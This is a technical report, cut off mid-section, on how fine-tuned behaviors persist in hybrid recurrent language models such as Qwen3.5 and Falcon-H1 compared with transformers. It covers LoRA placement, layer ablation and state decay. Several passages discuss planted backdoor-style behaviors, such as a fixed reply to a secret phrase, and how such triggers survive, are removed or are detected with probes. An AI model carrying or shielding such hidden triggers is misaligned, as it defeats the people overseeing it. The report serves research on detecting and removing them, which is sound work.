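# How fine-tuned behaviors persist in hybrid recurrent language models compared with transformers

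## How hybrid models work and what it means for a trained behavior to persist

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most recent language models are transformers, in which every layer that carries information between tokens uses softmax attention. This operation stores a record of each earlier token and compares the current token with all of them. Hybrid recurrent language models keep a few attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent layers, which compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory. Developers adopted this design mainly because it reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts. Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are both hybrids.

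After a model's initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining), developers usually train it further on a smaller set of examples. This fine-tuning can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, follow a house style, or perform a task such as writing database queries. Safety researchers also use fine-tuning to plant behaviors, such as a fixed reply to a secret phrase, and then test whether anyone can find or remove them. Most of the evidence on how long fine-tuned behaviors last comes from pure transformers. Hybrids have additional places to hold information and additional ways to lose it, so it is unclear whether this evidence applies to them.

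### The parts of a model

Every token has a vector, a list of numbers that holds what the layers have computed about that token so far. In Qwen3.5-27B the list has 5,120 entries, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and a layer's output just before the addition is called its write site. Because all layers add to the same sum, a researcher who finds a trace of a trained behavior in the residual stream still has to work out which layer added it.

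A softmax attention layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. Its output at token t is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to t:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and both sums run over tokens 1 to t. A key that closely matches the query gets a large weight, no matter how far back its token is. The layer therefore has to store every key and value (the KV cache), and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

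The MLP, or feed-forward network, processes each token separately and moves no information between tokens. Many large models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, which is a set of MLPs with a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

Like attention, a recurrent layer moves information along the text, but it carries forward only a state of fixed size, which uses less memory. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, calculated that at one billion parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, a transformer needs a 256 MiB cache, while a pure Mamba model needs 13.4 MiB.

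Mamba is the best-known recurrent layer of the state-space type, which builds on a linear recurrence. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced it in *Mamba*. The equations below, from *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), give the update that Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 use. The D term in the second line is the one Bae and colleagues include.

hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ

The layer runs this recurrence separately for each of its channels. In one channel, xₜ is the input at token t (a single number), hₜ is the state (a list of N numbers) and yₜ is the output. Bₜ sets how the input spreads over the N entries of the state, and Cₜ sets how much each entry contributes to the output. D passes the current input directly to the output. The step size Δₜ is positive and A is negative, so exp(Δₜ A) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the old state. The layer computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ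 from each token, but A and D are fixed after training.

Δₜ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the current token. If A = −1, a Δₜ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds almost nothing of the current token, while a Δₜ of 3 keeps about 5% and writes the current token strongly. A very large Δₜ wipes the old state, which Gu and Dao point out is useful where one text ends and an unrelated one begins.

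Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, stores a matrix of associations between keys and values. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define it by

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

Sₜ is the state, I is the identity matrix, and qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the query, key and value of the current token, much as in attention. The decay gate αₜ, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the state. The writing strength βₜ, also between 0 and 1, controls the overwrite. The factor in parentheses erases part of the value stored under the key kₜ, and the last term writes the new value vₜ under that key. If the key has length 1, βₜ = 1 replaces the old value completely and βₜ = 0 leaves it unchanged (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026, *Gated DeltaNet-2*). Mamba-2 has no such targeted erasure, so it can remove one association only by fading all of them. Kimi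 Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer in Moonshot's models, keeps the overwrite and gives each key channel its own decay rate.

Gates do not remove the limit on how much a state can hold. A state can hold only as many fully separate (orthogonal) keys as the key vectors have dimensions. Each layer runs parallel copies of the mechanism, called heads, and in Qwen3.5-27B the limit is 128 keys per head. Beyond that number, associations start to interfere with each other.

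### Sequential and parallel hybrids

A sequential hybrid alternates the two layer types. Qwen3.5 repeats a group of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, with an MLP after each layer. Information from a recurrent layer therefore has to pass through the residual stream before an attention layer can use it.

A parallel hybrid runs both mechanisms on the same input inside every block. The main example is Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In the notation of its technical report, *Falcon-H1* (2025), slightly simplified, a block with attention and Mamba-2 side by side and the MLP after them computes

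r′ = r + Attention(N(r)) + SSM(N(r))

r″ = r′ + MLP(N′(r′))

where r is the residual stream entering the block, r″ is the stream leaving it, SSM is the Mamba-2 branch, and N and N′ rescale the vector to a standard size. Each block thus has two write sites that feed the stream at the same moment, and a researcher who measures only r′ sees their sum.

In the smallest model in *Falcon-H1*, which has 0.5 billion parameters, the Mamba-2 branch of one block keeps a state of about 197,000 numbers (24 heads × 64 channels × 128 state entries), however long the text is. The attention branch of the same block stores 256 numbers for every token, so its memory matches the recurrent state in size at 768 tokens and is about 20 times as large at 16,000.

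Attention accounts for a small share of the parameters in both designs. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B has 4.4% of its parameters in attention, 18.8% in the recurrent layers and 26.2% in the MLPs. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 6.4% in attention, 34.6% in the recurrent layers and 43.4% in the MLPs.

Sequential designs are the most common among current open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The table draws on Qwen's model card, *Falcon-H1*, and an overview by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, which gives the layer counts for Ling and Nvidia's Nemotron. The layer counts for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

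| Model | Layout | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | sequential | Gated DeltaNet | 48 | 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | sequential | KDA | 69 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | sequential | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | sequential | Mamba-2 | 40 | 8 |
| Ling 2.5 | sequential | Lightning Attention | 7 for each attention layer | 1 for every 7 recurrent layers |
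| Falcon-H1-34B | parallel | Mamba-2 | 72 blocks with both | 72 blocks with both |

The largest of these is Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its 24 attention layers are sparse, unlike those in the textbook design. For each query, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, also changed the residual path with a component called Attention Residuals, which lets a layer selectively retrieve earlier layers' outputs instead of receiving their sum (Kimi, 2026). Tools built for an ordinary residual stream may need adjusting for such a model.

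### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the recurrent state

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the learned numbers in its matrices. In the standard form, the developer collects prompts with the desired responses and adjusts the weights step by step to make those responses more probable. If θ₀ is all the weights before fine-tuning, the weights afterward are θ₀ + Δθ, where Δθ is the change that produces the new behavior.

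Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for transformers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

(These letters are unrelated to the A and B of Mamba.) A W₀ with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns contains 26 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, for a total of about 164,000 numbers. Training starts with B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can keep BA as a separate adapter or add it into W₀. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it and recover the original model, so whether a LoRA-trained behavior persists is an interesting question only if the adapter stays in place or nobody has a copy of it.

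Fine-tuning can adapt the matrices in a hybrid's attention layers, recurrent layers or MLPs. Borobia and colleagues found that adapting the attention layers worked best in two small hybrids, but *Auto-Features* (2026), which trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B to mark car features in text, got the same accuracy with or without adapters on the recurrent layers.

An adapter on a recurrent layer changes how the layer computes its keys, values and gates, and hence what goes into the state. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, while the state starts empty (normally at zero), changes with each token and disappears when the text ends, as the KV cache does in a transformer. A model fine-tuned to answer in rhyme will therefore still do so in a new conversation. If a user instead asks for rhyme in the first message, the model holds that request only in its state and its cache, so the request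 doesn't carry over to a new conversation. However, an engineer can save a state and load it into another conversation, or train the starting state as if it were a set of weights.

### Forgetting and state decay

In this literature, "forgetting" refers to two separate processes, and confusing them leads to wrong predictions. In this report, forgetting means the loss of a behavior or skill because later training changed the weights. Researchers can detect it by comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts. Borobia and colleagues measure it this way, as the average change in accuracy on benchmarks other than the one they trained for. State decay means the fading of earlier content from the recurrent state within a single text, while the weights stay the same.

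In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the decay compounds. By token t, the model has multiplied what it wrote at token i by αᵢ₊₁ × αᵢ₊₂ × … × αₜ, where αₜ is the gate value at token t (exp(Δₜ A) in Mamba-2). If the gate stays at 0.99, less than 1% remains after 500 tokens. If it stays at 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues measured the consequences in pure recurrent models of 1.3 billion parameters, which have no attention layers. They hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it at the end. Mamba-2 retrieved it 99.2% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens and 30.4% at 8,000. Gated DeltaNet went from 98.4% to 91.8%, and the older DeltaNet, which overwrites but has no decay gate, still scored 98.8% at 8,000. Decay seemed to hurt retrieval on this task but help on a harder version that hid a number in the text. At 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet fell to 18.6% on the harder version, while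 Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%. Without decay, the state fills up, and the crowding destroys information that decay would have preserved. The researchers did not retrain the models between the short and long texts, so none of these losses is forgetting in the sense used here.

A fine-tuned disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts. It does not fade as the recurrent state decays, because the model applies the same fine-tuned weights at token 100,000 as at token 10. State decay can still affect the behavior indirectly, by removing information it depends on. Suppose a developer has trained the model to give a certain reply whenever a secret phrase occurs anywhere in the conversation. If the phrase came 8,000 tokens ago, the recurrent layers may no longer hold it, and the reply then depends on whether an attention layer can retrieve the phrase from the cache. The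 link between phrase and reply remains in the weights, and it would work again if someone repeated the phrase.

Later training can also alter the learned matrices that produce the gates αₜ and Δₜ, which can make the state fade faster. A model might then lose a behavior even though the weights that link trigger to response have hardly changed.

### Four tests of persistence

"Does the behavior persist?" is at least four questions, and a behavior can pass one test and fail another.

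*Lasting through a long text.* The experimenter keeps the weights fixed, puts more and more text before the test prompt and records how often the behavior appears. The behavior may become less frequent because the state has lost a trigger or an instruction, because the added text has shifted the model toward another style, or because the fine-tuning examples were all short. Repeating the trigger just before the test prompt helps distinguish the first cause from the other two.

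One form of persistence is surviving later training, which changes the weights while the prompts stay the same. Let p₀ be the rate of the behavior before fine-tuning, p₁ the rate just after it, and p₂ the rate after further training on something unrelated. A reasonable measure is the share retained, (p₂ − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀). If a model refused 10% of harmful requests at first, 90% after safety training and 50% after later training on code, it retained half of what the safety training added. If it had started at 40% instead, the same later rates would mean it retained only a fifth.

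One form of persistence is resistance to deliberate removal, whether by training against the behavior, editing particular weights, or blocking part of the residual stream while the model runs. We can measure this resistance by how much effort removal takes and how much unrelated ability the model loses. A behavior that no longer appears may still be easy to revive, which a relearning test checks with a brief round of further training. If an ability returns after a handful of examples, when a model that never had it needs thousands, the removal probably left much of it in place.

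A trained behavior can persist in the sense that researchers can detect it in the model's weights or activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). They often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. Looking inside the model matters most when its outputs seem normal, as when it has been trained to give a planted reply to a secret phrase that no tester knows. A hybrid gives researchers more places to look, because they can examine the recurrent state and the separate write sites as well as the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as deleting the signal and checking whether the behavior stops.

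### Why the models have to match

Determining whether architecture matters on any of these tests requires a hybrid and a transformer that differ in little else. Fine-tuning two well-known models is not enough, because published models differ in other ways. Raschka warns that these include training data, expert layers and numerical precision, so a gap in quality or speed cannot be credited to the hybrid layout alone. The same problem applies to persistence, probably more strongly, because a model that saw many refusals during pretraining may respond more readily to safety training and retain its effects longer, whatever its layers.

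Comparisons between hybrids have this problem too. Borobia and colleagues attribute the contrast between their two models to the sequential and parallel layouts, but the models also differ in size (0.8 billion and 0.5 billion parameters), recurrent layer (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2), developer and training data. The layout may well be the cause, but comparing these two models cannot establish that. *Falcon-H1* reports a better-controlled comparison. Its developers trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the blocks arranged in parallel, partly in parallel or in sequence, and kept the other settings identical. However, they compared training loss and did not examine fine-tuned behaviors.

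Matching the models is difficult because compute and training data can't both be equal. Bae and colleagues gave all their one-billion-parameter models the same compute budget. At a context of 8,000 tokens, a transformer needs about 18% more computation per sample than a Mamba model, so with equal compute it is trained on less text. Training both on the same amount of text instead gives the transformer more compute. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter states it, but equal data seems more important for studying trained behaviors, because the behaviors come from the data. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which include a transformer and a hybrid counterpart, come closest to a matched pair.

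Fine-tuning must also use the same examples in the same order, with comparable learning rates and adapters. Applying LoRA to every layer does not guarantee comparable adapters. In Qwen3.5-4B, *Auto-Features* trained 30.5 million parameters with adapters on all linear modules and 21.2 million without those on the recurrent layers, and a transformer of equal size would have a different number from either. The behavior should also start out equally strong in both models, because a weaker one may disappear sooner for that reason alone. Two runs of the same recipe can produce different results, so with only one run per architecture, a difference could come from the layers or from chance.

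## Which parts of a hybrid take up fine-tuning

Later training may overwrite some parts of a hybrid more than others, so whether a fine-tuned behavior persists may depend on which parts fine-tuning changed. Anyone who wants to find or remove the behavior also needs to know which parts those are. Some researchers have studied this by switching off one component of a finished model and measuring the damage, and others by training only one component and measuring the result.

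### Removing a component

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) switched off components of two small base models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In Qwen, a sequential hybrid, they skipped whole layers, including their MLPs. In Falcon, a parallel hybrid, they set the output of one branch to zero and left the other branch and the MLP running. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so a value of 7.6 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 7.6 equally likely tokens.

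Without its 18 recurrent layers, Qwen's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337, a factor of about 35,200. Without its 6 attention layers, it rose to 625, a factor of 82. Falcon's perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without the Mamba-2 branches, a factor of 53, and to 17.7 without attention, a factor of 3.2. A later paper on LoRA by the same researchers attributes the factors of 35,000 and 82 to both layouts, but they apply only to Qwen.

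The gap in Qwen doesn't suggest that a typical recurrent layer matters more than a typical attention layer. The recurrent condition removes three times as many layers, along with their MLPs. Its perplexity of 268,337 is no better than random guessing over Qwen3.5's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so the exact multiple means little. Removing the recurrent layers increased loss by 10.5, or 0.58 per layer, while removing the attention layers increased it by 4.4, or 0.74 per layer, although the effects of removing layers don't simply add up.

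A control experiment in the same paper supports this. Borobia and colleagues removed six randomly chosen layers from Qwen and repeated the test five times. Four of the draws gave an average perplexity of about 350, compared with 625 for removing attention. The fifth included the model's first layer, which is recurrent, and gave 204,370, raising the average across all five to 41,154. Three quarters of Qwen's layers are recurrent, so a random draw takes mostly recurrent layers. Apart from the first layer, removing them seems to have done no more harm than removing attention.

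Falcon allows a fairer comparison because both conditions disable 36 branches and keep every MLP. Its recurrent branches matter more than its attention branches for predicting the next token, although they contain over five times as many parameters. On benchmark questions the difference mostly disappears. Falcon's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.8% to about 22% whichever branch was missing, and guessing would give 25%. Removing attention from only the middle third of Falcon's blocks reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 40% to zero, while MMLU fell only to 44.1%.

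These results show that both models rely on both mechanisms when they run, but they are little evidence of where a fine-tuned behavior is stored. The models were base models with no added behavior, and removing a layer deletes its original function along with any changes from fine-tuning. A model that can no longer predict English will lose a fine-tuned behavior wherever it is stored. Even a less damaging removal could mislead. If a planted reply disappeared when the recurrent layers were removed, those layers might have stored the learned link between trigger and reply, or they might only have carried the trigger forward to an attention layer that stored the link.

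The paper's transformer control is also weak evidence that hybrids tolerate damage better. Removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by an average of about 5,400 in the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B and about 641,000 in the pure transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B. But one random selection of layers produced nearly all of the hybrid's average, and the transformer's average may be just as skewed. Tolerating the loss of layers is also a different property from keeping a trained behavior through later training.

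### Six adapter placements

Borobia and colleagues studied LoRA placement by training adapters on the same two base models. They placed the adapters on the attention layers, the recurrent layers, the MLPs, attention plus MLPs, recurrent layers plus MLPs, or all three. Each run used rank 16 and trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on 2,000 examples from GSM8K, CodeAlpaca (programming instructions) or UltraChat (general conversation). Covering every combination of model, placement and training set took 36 runs, all with the same random seed.

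The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent after each run. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 29.7% and Falcon 38.3%.

| Adapted parts | Qwen, math training | Qwen, code training | Qwen, chat training | Falcon, math training | Falcon, code training | Falcon, chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39.8 | 18.4 | 25.8 | 55.5 | 39.1 | 48.4 |
| Recurrent | 14.8 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 46.9 | 32.0 | 48.8 |
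| MLP | 38.3 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| Attention + MLP | 14.8 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 49.2 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Recurrent + MLP | 20.3 | 22.7 | 16.4 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 47.3 |
| All | 37.5 | 7.8 | 14.1 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 43.0 |

After training on GSM8K itself, attention adapters raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points, while recurrent adapters lowered it by 14.8. In Falcon, attention adapters raised accuracy by 17.2 points and recurrent adapters by 8.6. Attention adapters gave the best score in both models with the fewest trainable parameters (1.1 million in Qwen, compared with 10.8 million for adapters everywhere). The researchers conclude that attention is the best place for an adapter in either layout, and that adapting the recurrent layers is destructive in sequential hybrids but safe in parallel ones.

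In the same runs, code training lowered Qwen's math accuracy under every adapter placement, by 7.0 to 21.9 points. Chat training lowered it by 3.9 points with adapters on attention only and by 16.0 with adapters on both attention and MLPs. Falcon's math accuracy fell by up to 6.3 points after code training and rose by 4.7 to 10.9 after chat training. Borobia and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting in Qwen, the sequential model, and positive transfer in Falcon, the parallel one.

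Nearly all of that contrast comes from GSM8K. On the other three reported benchmarks (MMLU, science questions and commonsense sentence completion), no run moved either model's score more than about 4.3 points from its baseline. Broad forgetting would probably have shown up there too. Unlike the others, GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and end with an answer the grader can find, so a run could lower the score by disrupting the format of the answers without harming the arithmetic. Reading a sample of the failed answers would help show whether the format or the arithmetic was at fault.

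The code and chat runs, which make up two thirds of the total, also lack a usable measure of how well the model learned what it was taught. Neither model could write working programs before or after training (at most 0.6% of solutions passed), and no benchmark measured conversation. An adapter could therefore appear to prevent forgetting just because it taught the model little.

### Whether the recurrent layers cause the damage

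Changes to the recurrent layers don't fully explain Qwen's losses after math training. Qwen lost 14.8 points with adapters on the recurrent layers alone and 9.4 with adapters on the recurrent layers and MLPs. But it also lost 14.8 points with adapters on attention and MLPs, which left the recurrent layers unchanged, even though it gained more than 8 with adapters on either one alone. With adapters everywhere, including the recurrent layers, it gained 7.8.

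Borobia and colleagues suggest that attention and the MLPs can drift toward incompatible representations when the recurrent layers between them stay fixed, and that adapting all three lets the recurrent layers mediate. This explanation is possible, but it requires one mechanism for the harm from recurrent adapters and another for the harm from leaving them out, and they proposed it after seeing the result. They point out that adapting attention plus the MLPs did badly after all three kinds of training. After chat training, however, every placement that included the MLPs ended between 13.7% and 16.4%, so attention plus MLP was not unusual. The placements without MLPs stayed near 25%, and recurrent adapters alone did the second least harm of the six placements. The chat runs therefore suggest that the harm came from adapting the MLPs.

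Their explanation for the difference between layouts has a similar weakness. They argue that in a sequential hybrid, a changed recurrent layer alters the input to every later layer, whereas in a parallel hybrid, the two branches read the same input and can't corrupt each other. The claim about parallel hybrids holds only within one block. Each Falcon block adds both branches' outputs to the residual stream, and the next block's attention branch reads the sum, so a changed Mamba-2 branch in the first block can affect attention in the 35 blocks after it.

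The recurrent placement also covered different sets of matrices in the two models. Qwen had 90 adapters over 18 recurrent layers, or five per layer. Falcon had 36, one per block, on the matrix that projects the input into the Mamba-2 branch. The researchers left out Falcon's output projections and short convolutions because adapting them had made training unstable in preliminary experiments. Recurrent adapters may therefore have been safe in Falcon partly because these matrices were excluded. A fair test of the layouts would adapt corresponding matrices in both models.

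With the rank fixed at 16, the placements also differ up to tenfold in trainable parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of where the adapters sit from the effect of how many parameters they have. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) controlled for this in a transformer, choosing the rank so that every placement had about 349 million adapter parameters. Adapting all projections then worked better than adapting attention alone. That paper's goal was faster text generation, so the result may not carry over to math, but it is a reason to doubt that adapting attention alone would still work best in the hybrids if parameter counts were equal.

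### How much a single run can show

Borobia and colleagues tested GSM8K accuracy on 128 to 256 questions. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 256, the standard error is √(0.21 / 256), or about 2.9 percentage points. With 128 questions, it is 4.1 points. Qwen's math runs probably used 128 questions, because all seven scores in that comparison, including the baseline, are whole multiples of 1/128. If so, the baseline model solved 38 questions, the one with attention adapters 51, and the one with recurrent adapters 19.

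A drop from 38 to 19 is hard to attribute to the choice of questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the drop is nearly three standard errors. The ranking of the top placements is much less certain. In Qwen, fine-tuning attention, MLPs and all parts led to 51, 49 and 48 solved questions respectively, which is effectively a tie. In Falcon, attention led the next best placement by 4.7 points, or about one standard error.

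The standard error covers only the variation that comes from which questions were on the test. It doesn't include how much the score would change if the same adapter were trained again with a different random seed, which changes the starting values and the order of examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) measured this variation while training models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the paper estimates the training variation at roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The bad seed had damaged the answer format, and similar damage may also explain Qwen's losses on GSM8K.

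Experiments on a larger Qwen hybrid suggest that LoRA runs can differ by 10 to 17 points or more. Borobia and colleagues argue that effects of this size are well above the usual variation between runs, which may be true for many models. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-4B as a baseline for a method that tunes the initial recurrent state. The adapters were on the attention layers only, and were trained on about 48 correct programs and tested on 84 programming problems. At rank 24, gains ranged from 3.6 to 20.2 points across ten seeds. At rank 64, scores fell by 15.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.9 and individual changes from −41.7 to +13.1.

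So training attention adapters alone, with every recurrent weight unchanged, can cause a collapse as large as the one attributed to recurrent adapters. Young trained on far fewer examples at a higher learning rate, which probably made the results less stable than those of the placement study. Still, a single seed at rank 64 could have shown either a sizable gain or a severe collapse. Repeating the recurrent, attention-plus-MLP and all-parts runs on the smaller Qwen with five or ten seeds each would answer much of the question. Each run takes 15 to 40 minutes, so this would need little compute.

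Young also offers some support for the Falcon results. In Falcon-H1-7B, adapters on both attention and the Mamba-2 input projection raised programming accuracy from 40.5% to an average of 71.4% over three seeds. Training the recurrent input projection is therefore probably safe in Falcon, but we can't tell from this result whether the parallel layout is the reason.

### The placement check in Qwen3.5-4B

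*Auto-Features* tested the advice not to put adapters on recurrent layers by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B to mark car features in text. With adapters on all 200 linear modules, the model scored 64.54% on F1, which combines the share of marked passages that are correct with the share of correct passages found. Without adapters on the recurrent layers, it scored 64.49%.

The second of these placements, attention plus MLP, did as well here as adapting everything, although it lost 14.8 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The supposed conflict between attention and MLPs is therefore not a general property of sequential hybrids, or even of Qwen3.5. It could depend on model size or the task, or it could have come from one bad run.

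The tie leaves open whether the recurrent layers are useful to train and whether they are safe to train alone. Both runs adapted the MLPs in all 32 layers, which may have been enough for this task regardless of what else was trained, and the researchers did not try recurrent adapters by themselves. They trained the full placement on all three data splits but the reduced one on only the first, so the comparison uses one run of each. Their noise estimate of about 0.1 points comes from running identical weights several times, so it excludes variation between training runs. The result is compatible with a real difference of a point or two in either direction.

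The Qwen experiments also differ in how many adapters they put on each recurrent layer. *Auto-Features* used three (72 over 24 layers), while the small model had five. The parameter totals suggest that the two missing adapters are those for the small matrices that compute the decay gate and the writing strength. If so, only the small model's adapters could directly change how fast the state fades and how strongly each token overwrites it, which affects everything the layer does afterward. This might explain why recurrent adapters did harm in one study and none in the other, although adapting all parts of the small model changed the same gates and still improved its score. A run with recurrent adapters everywhere except the gates would test this explanation.

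### Projections and inner parameters

Work on Mamba models gives a reason to treat the parts of a recurrent layer separately. A Mamba layer has large linear projections that carry the token's vector in and the result out. The state-space module sits between them. It contains the matrices that compute Bₜ, Cₜ and the step size Δₜ from the projected input, and the fixed parameter A that sets the basic decay rates. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang et al., 2025) compared LoRA on the projections with LoRA on the state-space module.

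In a pure Mamba model, LoRA on the projections averaged 81.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. LoRA on the inner parameters averaged 76.9, and LoRA on both averaged 80.3, about the same as full fine-tuning at 80.5. The three LoRA setups ranked the same way on writing database queries (57.5 for the projections, 55.0 for the inner parameters and 57.0 for both) and on classifying images given as sequences of numbers (61.0, 52.3 and 58.4). Adapting both did better than adapting the projections alone on a few measures, including a test on photographs of faces.

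Galim and colleagues explain why the projections can do so much with a short proof. Let W_in be the input projection and u the vector entering it. The layer computes

B = W_B W_in u and C = W_C W_in u

and obtains the step size from W_in u through another matrix, W_Δ. Suppose we want the layer to behave as if fine-tuning had changed these to W_B′, W_C′ and W_Δ′. We can leave the originals in place and look for a new projection Ŵ with

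W_B Ŵ = W_B′ W_in, W_C Ŵ = W_C′ W_in and W_Δ Ŵ = W_Δ′ W_in

If the state has N entries and W_Δ has R rows, each column of Ŵ must satisfy 2N + R equations in D unknowns, where D is the width of the layer. The proof assumes that D is larger than 2N + R, so a solution exists, and training the projection can then have the same effect as any change to the three inner matrices. The proof uses a simplified layer with a separate projection for the content that enters the state. In a real Mamba layer, the same projection also produces that content, so changing it to adjust B and C changes the content too, and the effect may not match exactly.

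No change to a projection can reproduce a change to A, which doesn't depend on the input. In the original Mamba, each channel has N decay rates. A larger Δₜ speeds up all N decays together but doesn't change their rates relative to one another. A behavior that needs a different balance between short and long memory within a channel would therefore require training A, which LoRA does poorly.

The same paper proposes Sparse Dimension Tuning for this purpose. The method first trains the whole inner module briefly, then finds the channels and state entries whose decay changed most and trains only those, keeping 99% of the channels fixed. Combined with LoRA on the projections, it scored 81.1 on GLUE and 84.5 on database queries, compared with 80.8 and 83.5 for LoRA on both parts. The gains are small, which suggests that these tasks mostly didn't require new decay rates. A behavior that depends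 on remembering a trigger for thousands of tokens might require them, but none of the benchmarks tests such a behavior.

Galim and colleagues also tested Jamba, a sequential hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, adapting only the Mamba layers and keeping the attention layers fixed. On a task that turns structured data into sentences, LoRA on the Mamba projections scored 37.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few extra input vectors, scored 6.3. The recurrent layers of a sequential hybrid can evidently learn a new skill without changes to the attention layers. This result and the uneven results in Qwen make it unlikely that adapting recurrent layers is generally destructive in sequential hybrids.

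### Locating a trained change

Where a hybrid stores a fine-tuned behavior often depends on a default setting. LoRA users commonly adapt the query and value projections, a habit from transformers. *TokenGate* (2026), which presents a method for shortening prompts, did this with Qwen3.5-2B. It notes that modules with those names exist only in the full-attention layers, so the recurrent layers were not changed. In a model trained this way, all the learned changes are in the attention weights, even if the recurrent layers help produce the behavior. If a behavior persists differently in two hybrids, it is worth checking the adapter settings before attributing the difference to the architecture.

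Placement experiments show which parts can learn a behavior when the others stay fixed, but not which parts do learn it when all of them can change, as in full fine-tuning. To find that out, one could train adapters on all parts, then delete the adapters from one component at a time and measure how much of the behavior remains. Unlike removing a layer, this takes away only what fine-tuning added and leaves the original weights in place. Borobia and colleagues have released their trained adapters, including those for all parts, so a first version of the test would need no new training.

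## Whether the same training instills the same behavior in a hybrid and a transformer

A hybrid and a transformer may learn different behaviors from the same fine-tuning examples. Researchers have produced well-matched pairs for testing this by training both models from scratch on the same data, or by converting a trained transformer into a hybrid.

### How closely Olmo Hybrid matches Olmo 3

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained to resemble its existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B. A quarter of Olmo 3's layers use full attention, and the rest use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The comparison is therefore between recurrence and sliding-window attention, and a transformer with full attention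 in every layer might differ from the hybrid in other ways.

The hybrid and Olmo 3 were both trained on about 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same data and settings. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and 30 heads per layer, compared with 6.8 billion and 32 for Olmo 3. In mid-training, a late phase on selected text, Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size, used a lightly filtered data mixture and merged two runs. When they extended the hybrid to long texts, they removed the position encoding that Olmo 3's attention layers use.

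The hybrid and Olmo 3 were pretrained on equal data, but the hybrid was stronger on MMLU by the end of pretraining. It had reached Olmo 3's accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens. If the hybrid also scores higher after fine-tuning, that may just reflect this earlier advantage.

### Scores after each stage

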